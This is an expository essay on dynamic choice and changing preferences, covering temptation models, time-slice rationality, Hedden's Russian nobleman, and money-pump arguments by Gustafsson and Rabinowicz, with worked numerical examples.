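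In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson explain the wish to toss a coin by supposing that a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. For example, if a chance *p* of the treat is worth √*p* to a child, then picking a child is worth 1 and tossing is worth 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41. This conflicts with the principle that two options are equally good overall if they lead to equally good outcomes however the coin lands. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to drop the principle or to count the chances as part of the outcomes.

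Gustafsson takes the second course. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes, and the mother may prefer the fair one. Once the outcomes include this difference, she can choose by considering only the outcomes that are still possible.

### A stable ranking of menus

In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) count the options the agent had but did not take as part of the outcome. In their example, a person deciding in the morning where to have lunch would rather eat a vegetarian meal than a hamburger but expects to crave the hamburger at lunchtime. The person ranks a vegetarian-only menu first, a menu with both meals second, and a hamburger-only menu last.

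Let *u*(*x*) be the value of a meal when it is the only choice, and *v*(*x*) how tempting it is. A menu *A* is then worth

*U*(*A*) = max over *x* in *A* of [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max over *y* in *A* of *v*(*y*).

Suppose the vegetarian meal has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and the hamburger has *u* = 4 and *v* = 3. With both on the menu, the person chooses the vegetarian meal, because its *u* + *v* is 10 and the hamburger's is 7. Resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 3, from 10 to 7, so they would give up as much as 3 to go to a vegetarian restaurant. If the hamburger had *v* = 8, they would order it, and the menu would be worth only 4. In both cases they rank menus the same way in the morning and at lunchtime.

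The potential addict can be described as having one stable preference. Suppose that never starting is worth 6, and that starting and then stopping is worth 10 if someone has cut off the supply. If the drug is within reach, stopping takes self-control, which lowers that value by 12, to −2.

| What happens | Value at both nodes |
|---|---|
| Start, then stop with the supply cut off | 10 |
| Never start | 6 |
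| Start, then continue | 0 |
| Start, then stop with the drug within reach | −2 |

This person never starts, or gives up as much as 4 to have the supply cut off, just like a sophisticated person whose ranking reverses. In their work on changing tastes, Gul and Pesendorfer show that both accounts fit the choices of a saver who prefers an asset that is hard to sell. The saver could be protecting money from a later self, or avoiding a temptation that would make them worse off by their own judgment in every period.

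But the redescription implies that even before starting, the person thinks continuing would be better than stopping unaided. That may be true of someone who asks for help, but not of someone who sets out fully intending to stop alone. Hammond's potential addict, for example, at first likes that plan best.

Gul and Pesendorfer also assume that combining two menus produces a menu no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. They acknowledge that this excludes temptations that add up, such as several desserts that are harder to resist together than any one alone. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues that the excluded cases are plausible and may matter in practice.

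In *Harmful Addiction*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) assume that past drug use makes the drug more tempting but leaves the value of each option under commitment unchanged. The model can produce a cycle in which drug use climbs until the person checks into a rehabilitation centre, then climbs again after they leave. Becker and Murphy's addict would have no reason to pay for a stay that only kept drugs out of reach.

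### Changing tastes that look fixed

Even when a person's tastes change, their spending may look as if one fixed set of tastes produced it, as with the consumer who spent 60, 40 and 20. Selden and Wei give two broader conditions that guarantee this result for a consumer who spends over three periods.

Under the first condition, consumption in the first period multiplies later consumption by the same factor in both evaluations:

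*U*₁ = *f*₁(*g*(*c*₁)*c*₂, *g*(*c*₁)*c*₃) and *U*₂ = *f*₂(*g*(*c*₁)*c*₂, *g*(*c*₁)*c*₃).

The best amount to spend at first then depends on *g*, the consumer's income and the current price, but not on how they will divide the rest, so a change from *f*₁ to *f*₂ cannot affect this amount. Naive and sophisticated consumers spend the same, and both act as if *f*₂ had been their evaluation all along.

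The other condition requires the last period's consumption to have a constant value per unit. Suppose a consumer has 100 to spend at equal prices. At first they value a plan at 20 ln *c*₁ + 30 ln *c*₂ + *c*₃, so they spend 20 and plan to spend 30 and then 50. In the second period they value what remains at 40 ln *c*₂ + *c*₃, so they spend 40 and leave 40 for the last. Foresight would not have changed the first choice, because any extra savings would go to the last period, where each unit is worth 1. Someone with the fixed evaluation 20 ln *c*₁ + 40 ln *c*₂ + *c*₃ would also choose 20, 40 and 40.

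Selden and Wei do not know whether these are the only cases in which fixed tastes perfectly describe the spending. Even in such cases, fixed tastes don't describe the consumer, who really did plan to spend 30 in the second period.

### How finely to divide outcomes

If outcomes could be redescribed without limit, consistency would become a tautology, and Hammond accepted the same result for consequentialism. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A seems to have circular preferences, but "A when C was available" may be a different outcome from "A when B was available". With enough distinctions of this kind, the preferences are no longer circular, and Gustafsson points out that any sequence of choices would then be compatible with rationality.

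Enlarging the outcomes is sometimes reasonable. *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games* considers people who care about what another player would have done in parts of a game that the players never reached, and suggests counting those unrealised actions as part of the consequence. It is difficult to allow cases like this without allowing every other enlargement too.

The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different if and only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson objects that rationality might forbid both preference and indifference between two outcomes. If it does so for Abraham's choice between obeying God and saving Isaac, Broome's rule would treat the two as the same outcome. Gustafsson instead treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them, so Abraham's options stay distinct.

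A possible problem for Gustafsson's rule involves cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. Suppose a drinker can't taste a difference of one lump but can taste a difference of two. If rationality requires indifference between cups the drinker can't tell apart by taste, one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one is not the same as three. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can tell the first two cups apart indirectly, because the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three and the cup with two doesn't.

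Under either rule, the mother may distinguish a fair toss from an arbitrary choice. The situation is different for a person who has already paid to trade away A and can now pay to get it back. They might refuse because they dislike having been exploited, but Gustafsson thinks that the chance to keep A for free is by then a sunk cost, and that it is irrational to care about it. He also thinks it is irrational to care about one's plan for its own sake.

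These verdicts depend on judgements about what is worth caring about, and critics can object that such judgements don't belong in a theory of consistency. Under a purely formal theory, people could care about anything as long as their preferences fit together. Gustafsson admits that his restrictions go beyond a formal theory, and Broome replies that without some restrictions the requirements of rationality would rule out almost nothing. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) applies the objection to attitudes to risk. It argues that if an agent values certain prospects not just for the outcomes they may lead to, its choices in a decision tree cannot show that it has served its own ends badly.

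Broome is right that a theory must limit how outcomes can be redescribed if it is to criticise any choice. But a charge of inconsistency is then only as strong as the case for that limit. Few people would say the mother should ignore fairness, but many would disagree with Gustafsson about past exploitation. This dispute matters less for the potential addict, whose two rankings conflict however finely one divides the outcomes. Redescribing outcomes can explain away what people do more easily than what they planned to do.

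### Behaviour that would tell them apart

Evidence about people's plans and how they treat their future options is therefore more useful than a record of what they consumed. In Becker and Murphy's model, having an addictive drug available never harms anyone, because people take it only when their whole plan is better with it. Such a person might pay for treatment that reduces the stock of past use, but not for a device that only removes options. The Philippine bank clients who accepted limits on withdrawals for no extra interest are hard to fit into that model.

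Paying to restrict options doesn't show that a person's preferences shift, since people also do it to avoid temptation. But someone avoiding temptation may pay to remove an option they would have resisted, as the lunchtime customer would pay 3 to keep the hamburger off the menu. A sophisticated person whose ranking shifts gains nothing from removing an option their later self would refuse. So if a dieter never orders dessert but pays extra to eat where none is served, that is evidence of temptation.

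The two accounts may also differ on taxes. In *Harmful Addiction*, a tax makes cigarettes more expensive without removing the temptation, so smokers should oppose it. A model of shifting preferences by Gruber and Kőszegi implies that smokers should vote for a tax of at least $1 a pack to restrain their later selves. When a 2002 poll asked Connecticut voters about a 61-cent tax increase, 66% of smokers opposed it and 32% supported it. This result counts against the model's prediction, but it is weak evidence for temptation. Smokers who dislike paying more would also vote no, and some who voted yes may have wanted to reduce the state's budget deficit.

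An abandoned plan is better evidence of a shift, if the person learned nothing new. The consumer who planned to spend 30 and then 50 might buy bonds that pay those amounts in the second and third periods. In the second period they would sell some of the later bonds to spend 40, whereas someone with fixed tastes would have bought bonds that matched their spending from the start. Selden and Wei show that such purchases can reveal a naive consumer whose spending alone looks consistent. A sophisticated consumer would foresee the change and might never make a plan they later abandon.

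Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, used both kinds of evidence in an experiment similar to Machina's coin toss. In their main example, household A holds ten red lottery tickets, and the participant divides ten blue ones between A and household B. Most people give all ten to B, which makes the chances equal. If they then learn that the winning ticket is blue, most want to divide the blue tickets equally. Anyone who always redivides them this way gives A a 75% chance overall, with 50% from the red tickets and 25% from the blue.

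This looks like a reversal, whereas Machina's mother would let the first division stand. If participants cared about the overall chances and foresaw their own reversal, they should have preferred to commit in advance. About 40% did, and about 30% preferred to stay flexible. But the participants most likely to switch leaned towards flexibility. Commitment was most popular among those least likely to switch, who may just have wanted to avoid entering their choices twice.

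The researchers also asked participants to state beforehand what should happen in each case. Many gave B all the blue tickets and, in the same plan, asked for an equal division if the winning ticket turned out to be blue. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude was a stable preference for the simple rule of treating both households equally in whatever is still undecided.

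## The view that rationality makes no demands across time

One can accept that the potential addict's preferences really change without calling the change irrational. The person may have been careless in not predicting the craving, but that is a fault in their beliefs at the first node. On this view, there is no further fault in how the choice to start and the choice to continue fit together.

The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, argues that every requirement of rationality applies to a person at a single moment. One objection is that people who keep changing their minds seem irrational. Hedden imagines a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day without learning anything new. He seems irrational, while a hall full of physicists who disagree with one another does not. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists in the hall probably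 have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, he argues, rationality would require them to agree too.

Hedden gives two reasons for the view. The first is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present state of mind. The second comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys a traveller's body in New York and builds one exact copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the traveller, but one can work out what each copy should believe, given its evidence, without settling that question.

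If this is right, an earlier self has no more authority over a later one than another person has. Suppose a neighbour had decided last week that the potential addict would stop after the first trial. The person might listen if the neighbour knew more, or might not want to disappoint them, but the neighbour's decision alone would not make it irrational to continue. In Hedden's view, the person's own earlier decision likewise matters only through what they now remember, believe and care about.

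Part of this view is familiar from sophisticated choice, which treats the later self as someone whose behaviour one must predict. According to the blog post *Aggregating utility across time*, the most popular answer in dynamic decision theory is to treat one's future self like a different agent. Hedden applies the same idea to how we judge people as well as to how they should plan.

### The Russian nobleman

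Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, defines a tragic sequence as a series of acts that the agent, at every time, ranks below some other series it could have performed. He adapts one of his examples from a case by Derek Parfit.

A Russian nobleman of 20 is a fervent leftist, but he knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. At 60 he will inherit $100,000. He can now sign a binding contract that commits $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. Whether or not he signs, he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes at 60. The law forbids larger gifts. At both ages, he would rather give nothing to either side than $50,000 to each, because the two gifts would cancel out and use up the whole inheritance.

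The values below are invented to fit this description.

| Who receives $50,000 | Value at 20 | Value at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the left | 10 | 0 |
| Neither side | 6 | 6 |
| Both sides | 3 | 3 |
| Only the right | 0 | 10 |

At 20, signing raises the value from 6 to 10 if he gives nothing later, and from 0 to 3 if he gives to the right later. He therefore does better by signing, whatever he expects to do at 60. At 60, giving to the right raises the value from 6 to 10 if he never signed, and from 0 to 3 if he did. So he gives to both sides, although at both ages he ranks this below giving to neither.

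The nobleman reaches the same outcome whether or not he looks ahead. If he is naive, he signs because he hopes that only the left will receive money. If he is sophisticated, he predicts the later gift and signs to cancel it out. His choices are therefore coherent in Hammond's sense, even though his evaluations are dynamically inconsistent.

The potential addict's case is not tragic in this way, because the later self likes addiction best of all the outcomes, unless it also wishes it had never started. A tragic sequence gives a critic a stronger argument, because the critic doesn't have to side with one self against the other.

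Hedden assumes that the nobleman cannot bind himself. If he could, at 20 he would commit to giving to the left and not to the right. Under the invented values, he would give up as much as 7 to make that commitment.

### Why "ought" does not apply to the sequence

Many philosophers have argued that preferences are irrational if they lead to tragic sequences. Hedden sets out what he considers the best argument for this view, then rejects it. Applied to the nobleman, the argument is as follows.

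1. At 20 he ought to sign, because he prefers signing whatever he does later.
2. At 60 he ought to give to the right, because he prefers that whatever he did earlier.
3. He ought not to do both, because at both ages he would rather do neither.
4. He cannot obey all three of these instructions, so whatever he does, he will do something he ought not to do.
5. A rational agent never does what it rationally ought not to do, so nobody with these preferences can be rational.

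Hedden rejects the third step because "ought" applies only to an agent's options, and he does not think a series of acts spread over forty years is an option.

His theory of options starts from the idea that a rational "ought" is meant to guide people, support criticism of them and help predict what they will do. Suppose a hiker comes to a swollen creek that she can cross, though she seriously doubts that she can. It would be strange to call her irrational for looking for another way over. A second hiker has the same beliefs and desires but can't cross. If crossing were an option only for the first hiker, a theory might imply that she ought to cross and the second ought to go home, although the choice looks the same to both.

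Hedden concludes that an option must be something the agent can do, believes to be fully under its control, and has available simply because of its present beliefs and desires. He thinks only decisions meet these conditions. Both hikers can decide to try to cross, whatever happens next. The nobleman at 20 can likewise decide to give to the left and not to the right. That decision may be rational or irrational, but he can carry it out only if he cooperates at 60.

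Whether the nobleman makes a mistake therefore depends on what he believes about that cooperation. If he knows he will carry out whatever he decides, it is irrational for him to decide only to sign and leave the later gift open, because he could have decided to sign and then give nothing to the right. But he might make that decision, wrongly believe he will keep to it, and change his mind at 60. Or he might never have thought he could control his older self. Hedden argues that in both of these cases he gives to both sides without ever making an irrational decision.

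On the theory of options, "ought" doesn't strictly apply even to a trip to the grocery store, because the trip is a series of acts that takes time. Hedden accepts this, and holds that "ought" applies only to the decision to make the trip. A critic could agree that people choose only decisions and still hold that a life, or a period of it, can be irrational. The theory implies that the nobleman never chose his sequence of acts, but that doesn't quite show that nobody may judge him by it.

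### Two selves and two prisoners

Hedden compares the nobleman at 20 and at 60 to the two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both consider the outcome worse if they both betray than if neither does. Even when both betray, many philosophers do not call either prisoner irrational, or the pair irrational as a group. Hedden thinks we should say the same about the nobleman at the two ages.

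The nobleman's older self acts second and knows what the younger one did, but at 60 he prefers to give to the right in either case. Both selves would gain from an arrangement to give nothing, since each would get 6 instead of 3. But if the younger self kept to it, the older could get 10 by breaking it, much as the climber on step 1 of the ladder gains by going on to step 2.

One might object that prisoners need not care about each other, whereas most people care about their future selves. Hedden answers that such concern should already show in a person's present preferences. If the young nobleman cared what his older self would value, he might find signing less attractive. Hedden sees no reason to add a separate rule against defeating oneself once the values in the table include that concern.

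Hedden also uses the comparison to accuse his opponents of begging the question, because they assume that behaviour which isn't irrational between two people is irrational within one. They could reply that he assumes the opposite, so he needs his arguments about options and identity to support the comparison. Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments, answers it differently. Others would judge the sequence by weighing the two selves' values together, which requires a common scale.

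A case in which preferences don't shift gives Hedden's view some independent support. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end within a minute. Anyone who eats infinitely many slices goes to hell, and anyone who eats a finite number goes to heaven. Eating one more slice never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so someone who likes apple has reason to accept each slice, but accepting them all sends them to hell. This is a tragic sequence, but it's hard to see what is irrational about wanting a harmless slice of apple. The example involves infinity, so it may have little bearing on ordinary choices, but it suggests that a tragic sequence need not come from irrational preferences.

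### Faults at a single moment

Hedden leaves open that such preferences may be irrational for reasons that have nothing to do with sequences. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot have more reason to want the first of each pair than the second, because they would then have more reason to want A than to want A.

Hedden's later work makes a much stronger claim, which Lenman discusses in *Reasons without Humans* (2017), a review of Hedden's book. Hedden holds that there is only one rational set of ultimate preferences, meaning preferences between completely specified ways the world could be. If the nobleman's political change alters his ultimate preferences, he must be irrational at 20, at 60 or at both. So even if the two gifts are not a mistake as a pair, at least one of them may come from a preference he should not have had.

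Few people who find Hedden's view of the nobleman attractive will also want to accept this. Lenman objects that Hedden argues for it very quickly and that no human being has preferences between whole possible worlds. He also questions an example of an irrational preference that Hedden takes from Parfit. A man never cares about pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would. Lenman points out that the man seems to go wrong because his attitude to the same pain changes when the day arrives. That looks like a fault across time, and Hedden says there are no such faults.

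### Criticising people for how they change

People ordinarily criticise one another for vacillating as well as for what they think at a given moment. In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) argues that Hedden has not shown this practice to be mistaken.

Podgorski compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno concluded that an arrow never moves because at any single instant it occupies one place and does not move, but movement happens over an interval. Similarly, a person's present state of mind might settle what they should believe at each moment without settling everything about their rationality. For example, a police officer's order not to move can only be broken over an interval.

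Podgorski proposes that rational requirements across time govern processes like reasoning. Suppose one woman reasons from evidence to a belief. A second woman is struck by lightning halfway through the same reasoning and never reaches the belief. Lightning also strikes a third woman and puts her brain in the state of someone halfway through the reasoning, and she goes on to reach the belief. Together, the second and third women pass through every state of mind that the first did, but neither forms a belief in response to evidence. Podgorski concludes that the first woman did something rational that a list of her momentary states would leave out.

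Lenman imagines a person who forms every belief and makes every decision at random and, by an enormous fluke, always gets them right. She would meet all of Hedden's requirements at every moment, but she doesn't seem rational. Hedden can answer that reasoning is only a means to getting things right, and that limited creatures need it but ideal ones would not. He similarly compares stable intentions to a good memory, which is useful but not rationally required.

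Podgorski also challenges Hedden's explanation of the fickle physicist. Hedden says that the physicist's evidence supports only one set of beliefs, so he must be wrong for much of the day. But if a person's evidence includes what they already believe or know, it may change whenever their beliefs do. If it includes only what they are experiencing now, it will support little. Hedden needs evidence that can justify people's beliefs but doesn't change whenever they do.

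These replies make a good case that rationality includes some rules about change, but the rules Podgorski defends concern belief. Under a similar rule for preferences, a nobleman whose politics changed because of a blow to the head would be open to criticism, but one who became a conservative through forty years of careful thought would not, even though he would still give to both sides. Criticising him would require a rule about how acts at different times should fit together. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) comes closer by arguing that people must fill in the details of plans they have only partly worked out, but the nobleman could obey that rule and still drop his plan at 60.

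### Why there seem to be such norms

If there are no rational requirements across time, it is puzzling that some changes of mind seem so foolish. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, offers an explanation without deciding whether such requirements exist.

He describes a game show with a skiing holiday in box A and a beach holiday in box B. The contestant slightly prefers the beach and puts a $50 voucher in B. Moments later they come to prefer skiing, so they take A and lose the voucher. This seems irrational, because they could have had the skiing holiday and the voucher.

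In a second show, the prizes are a ranch holiday and a cruise. The contestant prefers the ranch, and everyone knows there is a five in six chance that it's in B, so the contestant puts the voucher there. The ranch turns out to be in A. The contestant takes A and loses $50 in the same way, but this time the loss just looks like bad luck.

Doody thinks the difference is that the first contestant could have hidden what went wrong, while the second contestant's bad luck was public whatever they did. Had the first contestant taken B, they would have looked like someone who knew what they wanted and got it. Doody argues that people depend on others' willingness to cooperate with them, so they have come to care about being able to tell a flattering and plausible story about themselves, even in private. By taking A, the first contestant failed to serve something they cared about at that moment, so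 someone who holds Hedden's kind of theory can criticise the choice without any rule about sequences.

The account also explains why we forgive some reversals. Doody borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Suppose he joins the army, finishes his training and then goes home. He would have done better to stay home, but few people would call him irrational, because far more is at stake than how his story sounds, months have passed, and such a choice can change a person's values. Doody says it is natural to think of the Russian nobleman as two different people, so on his account the older man has little reason to make his gifts fit the younger man's story.

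Much of this rests on a speculative story about social evolution. The pattern of forgiveness does not settle the matter either. As Doody notes, someone who believes in norms across time could say that all these people break one and that we excuse some of them. An alien who cares nothing for its reputation and leaves the voucher behind is a harder case for him. The alien still seems irrational, although it has no flattering story about itself to protect. Doody suggests that calling behaviour irrational is partly a way of pressing people to be predictable, and that we can't help treating the alien as one of us. That may be so, but accepting it means distrusting our intuition in the very case that would test his explanation.

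### Binding without obligation

In a blog post, DiGiovanni defends Hedden's view against theories that tell an agent to follow the policy that looked best before it learned its situation. In one example, an agent faces two transparent boxes, one of which holds a small prize. A predictor has put $1 million in the other only if it expected the agent to leave the small prize behind. Beforehand, the agent wants the predictor to expect this. But once the agent can see the million, it gets more money by taking both boxes.

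DiGiovanni thinks that an earlier self who can make the later self leave the smaller prize should do so. But merely intending to leave it neither binds the later self nor obliges it to follow through, just as announcing support for a social norm does not oblige other people to obey it. If the later self takes both boxes, the fault lies in the earlier self's inability to bind it.

Everyday intentions seem to work better than this. According to DiGiovanni, this is because they often change what the later self wants. Someone who has made the effort to get to the gym finds it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. Similarly, Hedden says in MIT EECS's profile *Using reason, again and again* that people buy gym memberships hoping their future selves will irrationally care about the wasted money. On this view, a contract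 that forbade the nobleman's later gift would help him at 20, but a solemn resolution would help only if it still motivated him at 60.

DiGiovanni's argument concerns selves who share their values but differ in what they know, so it does not by itself cover shifting preferences. The agent who sees the boxes has information that the earlier self lacked, which is a reason to follow its judgement. In Hedden's example, the nobleman's politics change without his learning anything that shows he was wrong at 20. Defending his later gift requires the further premise that a person's present wants determine what he should do, even when those wants have merely replaced earlier ones. Hedden accepts this premise, but someone could reject it and still agree with DiGiovanni about information.

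The shared values also give DiGiovanni a single standard for judging when a series of choices has made things worse. The nobleman's two selves share no such standard in general, though they happen to agree that giving to neither side is better than giving to both. The potential addict's selves disagree even about whether continuing made things worse.

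## What exploitation by a series of trades proves

The potential addict's two selves disagree, but both would rather have more money. So if someone could take money from an agent just by offering trades that it accepts, something would seem to be wrong with the agent, whichever of its rankings one favours. Decision theorists call such a series of offers a money pump. Gustafsson's strict standard requires the argument to show that an otherwise rational agent would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew all the offers in advance.

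### Preferences that run in a circle

The original example dates from 1955. A university dean has three contracts for a candidate. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the more prestigious job pays only slightly less. But they prefer C to A, because $1,000 matters more to them than the prestige. The candidate starts with A and pays the dean $20 each time to exchange A for C, C for B, and B for A. They then have the original contract back and are $60 poorer.

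Circular preferences like these can arise in sensible people who compare options on several points at once. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* gives an example with Christmas ornaments. Each of three boxes holds a red, a blue and a green ball, and the buyer can't tell similar shades apart. The only difference the buyer can see between the first and second boxes is that the second has a nicer blue ball. Between the second and third, it is that the third has a nicer green ball, and between the third and first, that the first has a nicer red ball. The buyer therefore prefers the second box to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

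In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that the candidate could foresee where the dean's trades would lead. Suppose for simplicity that only the last trade costs anything, and write A⁻ for contract A minus that payment. A candidate holding B would pay to get A, so accepting the second trade leads to A⁻. Refusing it leaves them with C, which they prefer to A⁻. So they would refuse the second trade, and accepting the first would leave them with C. Since they prefer C to A, they accept the first trade, stop there, and pay the dean nothing.

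Someone who doesn't know what is coming would still lose money, but that proves little, because better-informed people can take advantage of anyone.

### Pumps that foresight does not stop

Rabinowicz found that a persistent exploiter can overcome this defence. The exploiter offers a trade in each of three rounds, and repeats any offer the agent refuses in the next round. In the last round the agent will accept whatever trade is on offer, because it always prefers the new item to the one it holds. In the second round the agent foresees this, so it knows that accepting now will lead to one more trade in total than refusing. Each extra trade moves its final holding one step along the sequence A, C, B, A⁻, and it prefers each item in the sequence to the one before, so it accepts. The same reasoning applies in the first round. The agent therefore accepts all three trades and ends with A⁻, although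 it foresaw the whole series and could have kept A.

This argument assumes that the agent would keep choosing rationally, and keep expecting to, whatever it had done before. That assumption is doubtful. If accepting the first trade is the only rational choice, an agent that refuses it has acted irrationally, and it might then reasonably doubt that it will choose well in later rounds.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removes this weakness. In its Upfront Money Pump, the agent holds A and the exploiter makes up to three offers, stopping once the agent accepts one. The first is to leave the agent alone with A for a small payment, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer.

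| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap A for C | C | A | accept |
| Second: swap A for B | B | C, through the third offer | accept |
| First: pay to keep A | A⁻ | B, through the second offer | accept |

The agent pays at once for something it already had.

Here the argument assumes only that an agent that has chosen rationally so far will continue to do so and expects to. It needs no assumption about what the agent would do after an irrational choice. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. The agent would then face the second offer having chosen rationally so far, and would expect to keep doing so. If refusing the second offer were also rational, the agent would take C at the third. But it prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer would not be rational, and the agent would take B instead. It also prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing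 the first offer would not be rational either.

No such proof works for the repeated offers. To show that refusing the first offer is irrational, we must know that accepting it would lead to A⁻. But that depends on the agent's later choices, and we can assume the agent will make those rationally only if accepting was itself rational, which is what the proof would have to show.

The loss can be large. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a longer series in which each offer costs one cent more than the one that would follow it, and the first costs just over $1 million. The agent pays if it would always give up one more cent to get the option it prefers. Gustafsson (2024) restates the three-offer version in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* and complains that some philosophers still think foresight is a complete defence.

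A defender of the agent could say that it never had the option of keeping A for free, because at the first offer it cannot make its later self refuse the other two. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible at that point. The argument is against the preferences themselves, because only their circular structure prevents the agent from keeping A for free.

### Why these pumps do not condemn a shifting agent

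All these arguments assume that the agent's preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last. The candidate who buys back the full professorship still ranks the three contracts as they did at the start. Gustafsson does not consider it irrational to revise one's preferences, but adds that an agent who escapes a money pump by revising them has not shown that its old preferences were acceptable.

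The same assumption answers Hedden, who compared the selves in a tragic sequence to prisoners who betray each other. Gustafsson points out that the prisoners are in trouble only because they want different things. An agent facing a money pump has the same preferences at every offer and knows what it has already done, so its successive selves should have no difficulty cooperating. If they lose money anyway, a difference in what they want can't be the cause.

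That is a strong defence of the argument against circular preferences, but it doesn't work against someone like the Russian nobleman, whose selves at 20 and 60 really want different things. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't show that the potential addict is irrational either, because neither of the addict's rankings is circular and no single ranking guides both choices. To criticise agents whose preferences shift, one needs a pump that exploits the shift.

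### Swapping there and back

The simplest such pump has two trades. Suppose an agent has B, which it values at 5, and can trade it for A, which it values at 10. These values will later reverse, while a unit of money is always worth 1. The agent pays 1 to swap B for A, which raises its total from 5 to 9. When the values reverse, its total falls to 4, so it pays another 1 to swap back, which raises the total to 8. It now has B again but has lost 2. Its total is 3 by the earlier values and 8 by the later ones, when without trading it would have been 5 and 10.

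An agent with foresight avoids this pump. It expects to swap back, so it knows that the first trade leads to B minus 2, worth 3, and that refusing leaves it with B, worth 5. It refuses, and after the shift it already holds the item it then prefers. Repeating the offer wouldn't help the exploiter, because the later self has no reason to pay for something it already has.

Even the naive agent's loss is a clear loss only if having A in the meantime was worth nothing. Someone who buys skis every autumn and sells them for less every spring also ends each year with the same possessions and less money, but has had a winter of skiing.

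*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes a naive consumer who loses without any such compensation. The consumer has 3 units of food for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. Satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, and each day the consumer gives that day full weight and later days half. On the first day, a merchant offers to exchange the whole supply for 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units. The consumer thinks this is just as good, expects to keep to it, and accepts. On the second day, the consumer gives that day twice the weight of the third, so the merchant can exchange 1.84 and 0.92 units for the remaining 1.46 and 1.46. The consumer ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, less on every day than at the start, and the merchant keeps about a third of a unit.

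If the consumer is sophisticated, the merchant can make no profitable offer. Competition between merchants also protects the naive consumer. Competing merchants would offer 3, 1.5 and 1.5 on the first day and then exchange the last two amounts for 2 and 1, which returns the consumer to the original supply. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general result of this kind for consumers whose satisfaction in each period does not depend on what they consume in other periods. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) also say that where trading has costs, such losses are plausible only for people who mispredict their own behaviour.

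Economists have sometimes argued that few people can have unstable preferences, because few people trade themselves into poverty. These results undermine that argument, since people with unstable preferences may avoid poverty by dealing with more than one merchant. The results don't affect the philosophical argument in the same way, because Gustafsson's standard requires only one possible situation in which the agent loses.

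### Losses the agent sees coming

Foresight protected the agent with A and B because refusing the early trade made the later one pointless. Foresight does not help when the later offer will be attractive whatever the agent does first.

Suppose a dial stands at 0. Today the agent values each step up at 3, and tomorrow it will value each step down at 3. A merchant offers to move the dial up one step today for 2, and will offer to move it down one step tomorrow for 2, whatever happens today. Tomorrow's self will accept wherever the dial stands, because it gains 3 for a payment of 2. If today's self refuses, the dial will end at −1 with 2 paid, which today's self values at −5. If it accepts, the dial will end at 0 with 4 paid, which it values at −4, so it accepts. After both trades, the dial is back where it began and the merchant has 4. On both days the agent would rather have left the dial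 alone and kept its money.

The nobleman's two gifts have this structure, except that no merchant receives them. The agent doesn't need to predict its later choice, because a step up is worth more than it costs whatever that choice is. This pump therefore requires weaker assumptions about future rationality than the Upfront Money Pump.

The sophisticated potential addict can also knowingly pay for a device that forces them to stop. The device costs 3 and leaves them with 7, whereas never starting would leave them with 6. But they could have started and then stopped without paying, and both before and after starting, they prefer that to paying 3 and stopping.

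This payment looks very much like the one in the Upfront Money Pump, where the agent pays at the start to avoid later offers because it knows it would accept one of them. Gustafsson's reply about options out of reach seems to apply here too, since the only reason the person can't secure the free plan is that their preferences will shift. If that reply is enough to condemn circular preferences, a critic could say it also condemns shifting ones.

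If nobody had made any offers, the agent with circular preferences would have kept A and the agent with the dial would have kept 4, so the exploiter made both worse off. The potential addict, by contrast, would have stayed away from the drug and had 6 without the seller of the device. By the evaluation they have when they buy it, the seller has made them better off by 1. The payment of 3 is a loss only compared with what they could have had if they had been able to trust themselves, and many useful services, such as a wake-up call, involve a loss of that sort.

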